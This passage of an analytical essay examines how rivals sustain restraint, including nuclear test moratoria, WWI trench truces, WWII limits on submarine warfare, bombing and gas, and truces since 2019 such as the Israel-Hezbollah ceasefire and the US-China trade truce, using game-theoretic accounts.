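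Monitoring of this quality makes it hard to test a full-sized weapon in secret, but it does not reduce the desire to test. Stockpile stewardship, as the Americans call the maintenance of warheads without nuclear explosions, reduced that desire. Scientists inspect dismantled warheads for signs of ageing, replace worn components and simulate explosions on some of the world's fastest computers. They check the simulations against old test data and against subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. When Clinton committed to a treaty with no minimum yield in August 1995, he made support conditional on a stewardship programme.

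The idea of stewardship dates from the first moratorium. In September 1958, Sakharov proposed that the Soviet Union drop its rule that every weapon be tested before entering service, invest in computers and develop new ways to model how a device works. Khrushchev rejected the plan. *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023) reprints the passage from Sakharov's memoirs as an early statement of the essentials of stewardship.

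Stewardship lowers the temptation payoff in the repeated-game formula. If the gain from fishing alone fell from 5 to 3.5, the discount factor needed for restraint on the lake would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even without better monitoring. But stewardship helps countries with long test records more, because they have more data for their simulations, so the countries with the shortest records have the most to gain from testing again. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

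### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's order

Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000. On 2 November 2023, President Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, and he presented this as matching the position of the United States. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did. This condition was clearer than the one in 1959, at least for tests that everyone could detect.

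The American condition was less clear. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners expected explosions and others thought Trump meant missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. If the order referred to missile flights or subcritical experiments, the United States was already testing on an equal basis. If it referred to nuclear explosions, the condition required evidence that another country was conducting them.

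On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he mentioned Trump's order immediately before making the accusation. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) mentions similar American accusations against Russia.

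The seismic evidence did not settle the dispute. On the day of the speech, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, reported that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from those data alone. The two statements are compatible, but each side could cite the one that better supported its case. An ambassador's interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the first to refute the allegation. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, had "virtually no doubt" that the tremor was an explosion, according to IntelliNews (2026). The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR found that the tremor's waves could fit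 an explosion, but that a small earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Decoupling makes such cases harder. According to a 2012 US National Academies report summarised by Liang, the best result on record cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, in a salt dome. In rock like that at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, the factor would be between 20 and 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. But a tester cannot be sure in advance how well a cavity will muffle the blast, so Herter's argument about uncertainty still applies.

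Very small tests have limited military value. The National Academies judged that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety checks and with simple low-yield weapons. Explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could also help improve more advanced designs. An experiment just above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself would have fewer uses. Such tests would therefore be a poor way to attempt a breakout, especially for a country without a long test record. They could still end the moratorium if a rival treated them as a reason to resume testing.

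The five older nuclear powers all understand the treaty to forbid any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. They mostly disagree about whether someone has violated this ban. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but only after it enters into force, so the American and Chinese failure to ratify it has kept both countries from using them. Delay is also a problem, since the United States made its accusation more than five years after the alleged test, although its intelligence agencies may have suspected something much earlier.

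### Where the moratorium stood in late 2026

In September 2026, Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In October remarks, also published by the association, he said that the treaty had 188 signatories and that no state was openly violating it. In a mid-November interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It alarms me when states contemplate a return to nuclear testing," 2026), Floyd was still discussing how to preserve the moratorium. The last openly declared nuclear explosion was still North Korea's in September 2017.

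Governments and inspectors prepared that autumn to detect small or hidden tests. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled test, the kind the United States accuses China of conducting. In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia. One team searched for planted evidence of an imaginary test, while others played the inspected state.

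The nuclear powers could also allow visits without waiting for the treaty. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Hruby's version would expose relatively little, because a detector can show whether a chain reaction took place without revealing the design of the device. Visitors would not learn what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, and they would see only the experiments the host invited them to.

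## Unwritten restraint in the two world wars

Governments that observe a test moratorium are usually at peace and can negotiate, but some enemies have limited how they fought in the middle of a war. On the Western Front in the First World War, opposing soldiers limited their attacks on each other against their generals' wishes. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany began with limits on submarine attacks, city bombing and poison gas, but only the limit on gas lasted.

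### Live and let live

Much of what researchers know about the trench truces comes from the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who read diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all 57 British divisions. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of his 1980 book, *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, large battles made up only a tenth of soldiers' time in combat. The rest was small-scale fighting, in which soldiers could often choose how hard to fight.

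Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* takes its main example of restraint between enemies from Ashworth's history. Some truces began at supper time, since by November 1914 both armies were bringing up rations after dark and the line fell quiet at that hour. Others began in heavy rain, when nobody could attack, and continued after the weather cleared. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting to the other side, but these open arrangements became rare because commanders court-martialled several men and punished whole battalions.

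Soldiers then relied on wordless signals. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British how well they could shoot if they wanted to. In one sector, a British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. The Germans knew exactly when and where to take cover, though a staff officer would have taken the shelling for aggression.

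When one side went too far, the other often retaliated two or three times over. A British officer wrote that his men used rifle grenades only when the Germans became noisy, because three came back for every one they fired. This is harsher than tit-for-tat, and much harsher than Axelrod's recommendation to return only nine tenths of the provocation. Axelrod suggests that these exchanges seldom escalated because the side that started them could accept the heavier reply without retaliating again, and because many shots missed.

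Some soldiers apologised for their own side's fire. After a German salvo landed among British and German troops standing in the open, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet and shouted that he was sorry, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". In the Nottingham experiment, most claims that a defection was accidental were false, but those players risked nothing by lying, whereas the Saxon exposed himself to British fire to apologise.

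The truces also had to survive changes of personnel. About every eight days, a battalion of some 1,000 men changed places with another behind it, and the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements. Artillery was harder to restrain because gunners sat further back and had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen gave the gunners' forward observers delicacies and asked them not to start trouble. They also influenced the enemy's gunners by persuading their own artillery to shell the enemy infantry, who then pressed their own gunners to stop (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015, *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, drawing on Ashworth).

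### Orders that headquarters could check

The generals thought tacit truces hurt morale, but between battles they could not tell which soldiers were shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids were much harder to fake because the raiders came back with either prisoners or casualties. Between ten and 200 men entered an enemy trench to kill or capture the soldiers there. *General Sir Douglas Haig's Trench Raid Map* describes a map from about August 1916 with the results of 225 Allied and German raids glued onto it. According to Axelrod, the British command's original aim in introducing raids was to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces.

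After a raid, neither side knew whether another would follow, or when. Headquarters also decided how large the retaliatory raid would be, so the men in the trenches could no longer let the fighting die down. Many now felt they owed their dead friends revenge. Opposing battalions could keep a bargain only while their superiors left them some choice about how to fight.

Raids don't explain all of the fighting. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased. Northcott and Alexandrova point to his distinction between elite units, which rarely made truces, and ordinary units, which often did. Tunnelling under enemy trenches also disrupted truces. These details help explain where truces arose, while Axelrod's theory mainly concerns how they could last.

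### Whether shooting paid

Axelrod assumed that, whatever the enemy did, a battalion gained in the short run by shooting to kill, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters ordered a major battle. Gowa (1986), in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, quotes Ashworth's view that soldiers who limited their aggression improved their own chances of survival. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma. Gelman and Basbøll (2014), in *When do stories work?*, say that a soldier does best to keep his head down and not shoot, and that commanders have to change the game to make him fight.

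If they are right, the temptation payoff was lower than the reward for mutual restraint. A soldier who does worse by shooting even when the enemy shoots has no dilemma and needs no threat to keep him quiet. If he does worse only when the enemy holds fire, he is in an assurance game, and the snipers' displays and the punctual evening gun would have helped mainly by making each side predictable.

The payoffs probably differed by weapon. A rifleman who raised his head to fire put himself in immediate danger, so Gelman and Basbøll's account fits him well. A gunner far behind the line could shell a road full of ration wagons at little risk. One British soldier thought this would be easy, but expected the Germans to respond by cutting off British rations. In that case, attacking offered a gain and fear of retaliation discouraged it, as Axelrod's theory requires.

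Simple tit-for-tat fits the record less well. If both sides had followed it without errors, there would have been no breaches, but breaches were common. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points to attacks and reprisals that continued for long periods without escalating. Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to Ashworth's explanation, since the soldiers already understood reciprocity and many foresaw the effects of raiding. Their criticism is strong for the trenches, where the letters survive, but it matters less where nobody recorded the parties' reasons.

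### Three limits in the Second World War

Between the wars, many people condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using poison gas. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid all three. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) asks why some accidents led to escalation while the two sides disregarded others.

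His answer is military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight a war. If a service believes in the method being restricted, it plans and trains for it, treats the enemy's accidents as deliberate and presses for permission to respond. If the method does not fit how the service wants to fight, it accepts that the accidents were unintended and plays down information that might provoke escalation. The table shows how this applies to the three limits.

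| Limit | German service | British service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | U-boat arm trained to attack trade | Royal Navy thought little of such attacks | Germany largely abandoned it against Britain by October 1939, Britain in spring 1940 |
| Bombing of cities | Air force prepared mainly to support the army | Air force believed bombing could win wars | Broke down in stages during 1940 |
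| Poison gas | Army planned for fast, mobile war | Army had little interest in using gas first | Held between them throughout the war |

### The sinking of the *Athenia*

The London Protocol of 1936 forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of those on board. Hitler ordered his U-boats to obey it because he hoped to avoid war with Britain and remembered that unrestricted attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people by Legro's count.

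The captain, Lemp, had orders to spare such ships and probably did not know that he was attacking a liner. Legro thinks Lemp's training made the mistake likely. U-boat crews learned to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and they did not receive instructions on following the rules until the eve of war. Lemp said the ship was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both claims, but some other accounts describe the *Athenia* as blacked out, which would make an ordinary mistake more plausible.

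Britain believed the attack was intentional. Germany denied responsibility, and its navy concealed the truth even after Lemp had returned and reported what he had done, which ruled out an apology like the Saxon's. Britain responded with defensive measures, some of which, in Legro's view, violated the intent of the protocol if not its wording. It armed merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. German submariners argued that they could no longer treat such ships as civilian, and the protocol was unclear on this point. They used the British measures to press for unrestricted attacks.

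Legro contrasts the *Athenia* with two British incidents. A British submarine sank another by mistake, and in December 1939 HMS *Salmon* let the German liner *Bremen* pass despite strong reasons to torpedo it. The *Salmon*'s restraint fits his theory. But the mistaken sinking shows that Royal Navy crews could also misidentify a target, so it is hard to say how much of Lemp's error came from his training.

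A simpler explanation is that Germany had more to gain from unrestricted submarine attacks. Britain depended on imports by sea, while the Royal Navy could stop most German trade with surface ships. Legro replies that Germany expected no significant advantage from unrestricted attacks in 1939. It had about 26 ocean-going U-boats, only a third of which could normally be on station at once, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300. This helps explain why Hitler wanted restraint at first, but sinking merchant ships was still the most promising use for the boats Germany had.

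### From conditional pledges to the Blitz

On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany accepted. Nobody settled whether a factory in the middle of a town was a legitimate target. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but Britain did not respond by bombing German cities. British aircrews attacked warships and dropped leaflets instead.

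On 10 May 1940, the day Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, German crews sent to bomb a French airfield got lost and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. The German government blamed Allied aircraft and threatened retaliation.

Four days later, the German air force bombed Rotterdam. Commanders had ordered the raid to help their troops take the city, then tried to stop it because the Dutch were negotiating a surrender. Some crews saw the signal flares and turned back, but more than 50 bombers did not. By most estimates, about 850 people died. Allied reports gave the death toll as 30,000 and described the raid as deliberate terror.

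On 15 May, the British cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine, and that night nearly 100 bombers set out, mainly for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr. The bombing of Rotterdam made the decision easier to justify, but ministers had already been discussing such attacks and were trying to relieve the front in France. The crews had orders to hit military and industrial targets but could rarely find them in the dark. A British inquiry in 1941 found that only about one in ten of the aircraft recorded as attacking targets in the Ruhr had come within five miles of them. Germans on the ground saw bombs falling on houses and farmland, and many concluded that the British were aiming at civilians.

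Only Hitler could order the bombing of London. On the night of 24 August, German crews looking for oil tanks and an aircraft factory east of London bombed the city, probably by mistake. Churchill treated this as an attack on the capital. In July he had asked for a raid on Berlin to be ready as a reply, and British bombers attacked Berlin the next night with orders to hit industrial and military sites. They did little damage through the cloud, but later raids killed Berliners, and the German leadership called them attacks on civilians. On 4 September, Hitler promised to erase British cities. Three days later, hundreds of German bombers attacked the London docks. This was the first major raid of the Blitz, and by the following May the Blitz had killed more than 40,000 civilians.

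The exchange in late August looks like tit-for-tat with noise, since a navigational error led to a deliberate reprisal and then a much larger one. But both sides also had military reasons to escalate. German air commanders wanted to draw British fighters into battle over London before an invasion. Britain had no army on the Continent after June and few ways to strike Germany except by bombing. Britain had not retaliated for the bombing of Warsaw, a far clearer violation than a few stray bombs on London, when it stood to lose more by starting an exchange.

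That pattern partly fits Legro's theory. The British air force had wanted for years to bomb German industry, so it was ready to move first once ministers agreed. The theory explains less about Hitler's decision in September, because Germany had built its air force mainly to support the army. Reprisal and the hope of defeating Britain quickly explain that decision better.

### Why neither side used gas

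Britain and Germany had both ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, though Britain had reserved the right to reply in kind. In September 1939 they again assured each other that they would observe the protocol. Both held large stocks of gas. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, so moral objections cannot explain its restraint on the battlefield.

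This limit survived accidents too. In September 1939, mustard gas from a Polish mine killed German soldiers near Jasło. Germany accused Britain of supplying the gas but did not use gas in return. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari, unaware that it was carrying mustard bombs. The gas killed dozens of people. The Allies had brought it only for retaliation, and they kept the incident quiet.

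Fear of retaliation clearly contributed to restraint in the use of gas. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too. Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate in kind, but not against the United States, which could. Deterrence can't be the whole explanation, because in 1939 the British and German governments also dreaded an exchange of air raids on cities, and that fear did not prevent one.

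Legro would add that neither army thought gas suited its way of fighting. In July 1944, Churchill asked for a study of gas attacks on Germany. His military chiefs advised against the attacks, partly because they expected Germany to retaliate, so their advice fits both Legro's explanation and deterrence.

Gas also differed from bombing in ways that have little to do with culture. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas a rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. The pledges on bombing allowed attacks on military targets, so the intended target of almost every raid was open to dispute. Raids took place night after night and most crews missed, whereas gas accidents were rare, as Morrow's findings on weapons that commanders control would suggest.

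### How much three cases can settle

The three limits involved the same two enemies in the same war, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain why only one held. But the limits differed in military culture, how clear the rule was, how often accidents happened and what each side could gain, and three cases are too few to separate these four explanations. If each limit had been equally likely to hold or fail, guessing would have predicted all three outcomes correctly one time in eight, and Legro already knew the outcomes when he developed his theory.

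Although the cases are few, the deaths at Jasło and Bari show that a serious incident does not always end restraint, and the British chiefs' advice on gas is hard to reconcile with the view that armed forces always press for escalation.

The war in the Pacific is a harder test of Legro's explanation. The US Navy had trained its submarines mainly to attack warships. The United States had supported the rules protecting merchant ships, but within hours of Pearl Harbor it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, an island country that depended on imports. American officers had been considering such a campaign for months, so the navy's thinking had begun to change before the attack. Even so, the value of cutting off Japan's supplies predicts the order better than the navy's training does.

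## Truces and moratoria since 2019

Much of the evidence about the truces and moratoria since 2019 is still secret, but the parties published most of their terms and argued about them in public. Russia officially kept a moratorium on intermediate-range missiles until 2025. In spring 2025, Russia and Ukraine agreed not to attack each other's energy sites for a month. A ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah lasted 15 months despite Israeli strikes nearly every day. The United States and China have kept renewing a trade truce that each accuses the other of undermining.

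### Russia's missile moratorium

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After the United States left it in 2019, President Putin promised that Russia would not station such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited Washington to do the same. The United States and its NATO allies refused almost at once because they believed Russia was already violating its own moratorium (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Russia had deployed the 9M729, a cruise missile that the Americans said could fly further than the treaty allowed. Russia denied this. If the Americans were right, accepting the offer would have left Russia with the only such missiles in Europe.

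No inspectors checked either side. In October 2020, Putin suggested that inspectors could confirm there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic. In return, Russia wanted to inspect American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland to make sure their launchers could not fire offensive missiles. A visit to Kaliningrad would not have settled the missile's range or shown how many Russia had elsewhere. Still, Washington later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but then withdrew from the talks because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

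The trigger was the deployment of American missiles, but Putin had not said what counted as deployment. In 2024, the US Army took its Typhon launcher to the Philippines for exercises and left it there. The Typhon can fire the Tomahawk cruise missile, and the treaty would have banned ground-launched Tomahawks. Russia's deputy foreign minister warned that such deployments would end the moratorium. In July 2025, Typhon crews joined exercises in Australia, and Germany said it wanted to buy launchers of its own.

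On 4 August 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. The ministry's reason, according to The Kyiv Independent, was that the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Putin had set a stricter condition. Under it, a launcher in the Philippines would have released Russia only in Asia, and a plan to station missiles in Germany would not have released it anywhere. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025), the ministry also complained that NATO had never declared a moratorium in return. But NATO had refused in 2019, so its refusal can't explain why Russia waited six years.

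A new Russian missile helps explain the timing. Three days before the announcement, Putin said that Russia had begun serial production of the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile it had first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. The president of Belarus expected his country to host it, and at the end of 2025 Russia announced that it had entered service there. By then, keeping the moratorium would have restricted Russia more than it did in 2019, when Russia had less to deploy.

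The American plans also gave Russia reason for concern, but the United States wanted intermediate-range missiles in Asia mainly because of China, which the INF Treaty had never bound. To keep Russia's moratorium in force there, the United States would have had to restrain itself towards China as well, and China was offering nothing in return.

### The pause on energy strikes

In March 2025, President Trump asked Putin for a complete 30-day ceasefire in Ukraine, which Kyiv had already accepted. In a call on 18 March, Putin agreed only to a narrower pause, and the two governments then described it differently. The American account, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2025), refers to an "energy and infrastructure ceasefire" but gives no start date, duration or means of checking compliance.

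The Kremlin's account of the pause covered only energy infrastructure, as the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, pointed out. According to S&P Global, the Kremlin said that the pause was limited to 30 days and that Putin had immediately ordered his forces to observe it. Ukraine did not take part in the call. The next day, a statement from the President of Ukraine (2025) referred to strikes on "energy and other civilian infrastructure". A Russian attack on a civilian port or railway bridge would therefore have broken the pause as Kyiv and Washington described it, but not as Moscow did.

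The two sides would also have given up different things under the pause. Russian strikes had crippled Ukraine's energy supply, while Ukrainian drones had caused serious problems for Russia's refineries, which supply fuel to both its army and civilians. When the Kremlin announced the pause, it was unclear whether Ukraine would stop attacking the refineries.

American officials held separate talks with Russia and Ukraine in Saudi Arabia and announced on 25 March that both would work out how to carry out the ban. The Kremlin then published a list of protected sites, including refineries, pipelines, fuel stores, power stations and dams. It counted the 30 days from 18 March, but Kyiv counted from 25 March, so a strike in the intervening week violated the ban only under Russia's count.

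Monitoring could have helped establish who was responsible for damage, but it was hardly needed to detect serious damage, since anyone can see a burning refinery. When a gas metering station at Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region near the Ukrainian border, caught fire on 21 March, each side accused the other of attacking it, and no neutral body was there to investigate. Accusations continued after the Kremlin published its list of protected sites, so disagreement about which sites were covered was not the only problem.

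On 18 April, the Kremlin said the month set for the pause in energy strikes was over. By Kyiv's count, about a week was left. Russia and Ukraine did not renew the pause, and by that autumn both were attacking energy sites much more heavily.

Under Moscow's terms, the pause had expired, but Trump had meant it to lead to a maritime truce, a full ceasefire and then permanent peace. President Zelenskyy said Russia was "not ready even for the first step" (DW, 2025). The parties had agreed to a pause without agreeing on its purpose, which made renewal unlikely even if both had kept to it.

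### Israel, Hezbollah and the Mechanism

The ceasefire in Lebanon had far more detailed terms. It took effect on 27 November 2024, and de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield (2024) sent the text to the UN Security Council on behalf of France and the United States in *Letter dated 29 November 2024*. Israel was to carry out no offensive military operations against targets in Lebanon, and the Lebanese government was to prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from attacking Israel. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia that had fought the war, was not a party to the agreement. Israeli forces were to withdraw within 60 days while the Lebanese army moved into the area south of the Litani River and dismantled Hezbollah's positions there.

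This ceasefire also had a monitoring body, which most ceasefires lack. The United States chaired it, and France, Israel, Lebanon and the UN peacekeeping force, UNIFIL, took part. The parties called it the Mechanism and agreed to report alleged violations to it.

The parties disagreed most about self-defence. The fourth paragraph of the ceasefire terms preserved each state's right to defend itself but gave no examples. Washington had also given Israel a side letter, which, according to The Washington Institute, allowed Israeli forces to respond at any time to imminent threats and violations in southern Lebanon, and elsewhere in the country if the Lebanese army failed to act on a reported violation. If Israel bombed a warehouse where it believed Hezbollah was storing rockets, Israel would call this self-defence and Lebanon would call it an offensive operation. The Mechanism could inspect the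 site, but the terms gave it no power to decide which description was right.

In January 2025, Israel reported that the Mechanism had dealt with 65% of Israel's complaints, and that Israel had responded when the Lebanese army did not act within 72 hours (The Washington Institute summarises the report). Israel was therefore both making the complaints and enforcing them, and its only outside check was the United States, which had written the side letter.

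Observers had no difficulty finding violations. UNIFIL's *One-year since the Cessation of Hostilities agreement* gives these totals for the first year:

| What UNIFIL recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| Violations of Lebanese airspace | Almost 7,800 |
| Israeli military activities north of the boundary | Over 2,500 |
| Projectile paths across the boundary, nearly all from the Israeli side | Over 1,000 |
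| Air attacks | Over 100 |
| Illegal weapons caches | Over 360 |

These figures do not measure each side's share of the blame. A surveillance flight counts as much as an air attack, and a cache that Hezbollah buried before the ceasefire shows unfinished disarmament but not necessarily a new violation. UNIFIL monitored only the south. ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, counted 1,846 Israeli attacks across Lebanon in roughly the first 13 months of the ceasefire, according to Arab News. On average, only two days a month passed without an attack. The Mechanism's members met about once a month during the same period.

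Crisis Group's *Reinforcing the Shaky Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire* reports that Hezbollah claimed only one attack on northern Israel, a few days into the ceasefire, and largely cooperated with its own disarmament south of the Litani. Hezbollah denied involvement in two rocket attacks on Israel in March 2025, which the Lebanese army blamed on rogue Hamas operatives. Under Kydd and Walter's model, we would expect such attacks to damage Israel's trust in the Lebanese government, but the ceasefire survived them.

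Hezbollah held back because it was the weaker side, which is similar to Jensehaugen and Rustad's explanation of why Hamas did not declare the Gaza ceasefire over. The previous war had devastated Hezbollah, and it could expect another to be worse. It did not retaliate even when Israel killed the group's chief of staff, Haytham Ali Tabtabai, in Beirut in November 2025.

Withdrawal and disarmament also stalled. Israel missed the 60-day withdrawal deadline, arguing that Lebanon had not fully enforced the agreement. It withdrew from most of southern Lebanon in February 2025 but kept five positions there. In January 2026, the Lebanese army announced that it had finished the first phase of its disarmament plan, except in areas that Israel still occupied. Hezbollah then refused to disarm north of the Litani until Israel stopped its strikes and left. The terms required Israel to withdraw "in parallel"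 with the Lebanese deployment, so each side could argue that the other had to act next.

### How the ceasefire collapsed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within two days Hezbollah fired at Israel, saying it was responding to his death. According to Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the projectiles reportedly landed in open areas or were intercepted. Israel's first airstrikes in reply killed at least 31 people. Hezbollah later described its attack as a defensive act after more than a year of Israeli strikes, unrelated to the war on Iran. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Hezbollah had first cited Khamenei's death and had endured the same strikes for months without responding. But those strikes had also reduced what it stood to lose by ending its restraint.

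The Lebanese government condemned the attack and ordered the arrest of those responsible. Israel had enough evidence that Beirut had not chosen this war, but escalated anyway because it now aimed to eliminate the threat from Hezbollah. Israel's confidence in the government's good faith made little difference because the government could not control Hezbollah.

By late June, Lebanese authorities had counted 4,230 dead. The parties announced a ten-day truce on 16 April and further ceasefires in June, but the United Nations' July report, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026), describes hostilities continuing despite them. On 26 June, Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework for a wider peace. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes its pilot zones, in each of which Hezbollah disarms, the Lebanese army takes over and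 Israeli troops leave. This follows Schelling's advice to proceed in small steps. But the framework again preserved both states' right to defend themselves, left the details to a later security annex and did not include Hezbollah, which rejected it.

The pilot programme began in July, when Israeli troops left the town of Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh and the Lebanese army moved in. Talks stalled in August. On 30 November, Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) reported Israeli airstrikes on two places, one of them the neighbouring town of Zawtar al-Sharqiyah. Two days later, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel-Lebanon military talks resume next week amid push to disarm Hezbollah* reported that military delegations would meet again the following week. Israel still maintained that its forces would stay until Hezbollah disarmed.

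It is also uncertain who will monitor the next agreement. UNIFIL's mandate expires on 31 December 2026. The UN Secretary-General proposed three possible successors, with about 5,500, 3,400 or 2,000 uniformed personnel. He said only the largest could investigate violations north of the Litani, where Hezbollah has refused to disarm. France is drafting a resolution for a new force, but Naharnet's *Lebanon, Israel to hold 8th round of talks before year-end* (2026) reports that Israel opposes one and wants the Israeli and Lebanese armies to work together directly, which Lebanon has rejected.

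### The US–China trade truce

In spring 2025, the United States and China raised tariffs on each other to well over 100%. In Geneva on 12 May, they agreed to cut most of these for 90 days, and China also promised to suspend the other countermeasures it had taken since early April. Those included export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within three weeks, Trump accused China of violating the agreement. That dispute and each later one ended in new talks.

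| Period | American complaint | Chinese complaint | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | China was slow to license rare-earth exports | New American limits on chips and chip-design software | A call between the leaders and talks in London |
| September–October 2025 | China greatly widened its rare-earth controls | The United States extended export controls to affiliates of listed firms | A summit in Busan, South Korea, after which both suspended these measures for a year |
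| September–November 2026 | China bought too few farm products other than soybeans | Washington planned new tariffs to replace ones its courts had struck down | An extension to 10 January 2027 |

Monitoring was usually easy, because governments publish their tariffs and export rules, and companies soon notice when a licence does not arrive. But the parties disagreed about whether particular measures fell under the truce. Washington saw its rule on affiliates as closing a loophole in existing security controls that let listed firms buy through subsidiaries, while Beijing saw it as a new restriction on thousands of companies during a truce. Slow licensing is even harder to judge, since a delay can be a deliberate violation or caused by an overloaded office.

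Officials who write export rules for security reasons could unintentionally upset the truce, and so could judges. When American courts invalidated Trump's emergency tariffs, they removed part of what the two sides had been bargaining over. The administration said it would replace the tariffs using Section 301 of the Trade Act. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China's tariff commission warned that it would watch what Washington did and adjust its countermeasures. A replacement tariff could restore the old balance or break the truce, depending on whether it is compared with the rates before or after the ruling.

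Both sides had strong reasons to repair the truce. Each had shown in October 2025 that it could respond within days and hurt the other badly. The truce also had an end date, so the suspended penalties would return unless the governments acted. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned in September that expiry would automatically restore Chinese export controls and could halt production of goods from smartphones to fighter jets. An automatic penalty is a more credible threat than one a leader has to decide to carry out, but it can also take effect by accident if talks run late.

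The United States was lenient about China's farm purchases. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other products. He still agreed to extend the truce, and both governments put the extension into effect in November. China kept its additional 24% tariff, its port fees and its wider rare-earth controls suspended. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States also kept its rule on affiliates and its measures against Chinese shipping suspended.

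The United States and China had settled little else when they extended the truce. After a summit in Washington in September, they had proposed cutting tariffs on about $60 billion of goods, but they had not finalised the plan. The truce may also be giving each side time to depend less on the other. If the United States finds other sources of rare earths, or China learns to make the chips it now imports, that side will have less reason to renew the truce.

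### Comparing the four cases

| Arrangement | Who watched | What the parties disputed | Who else could upset it | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
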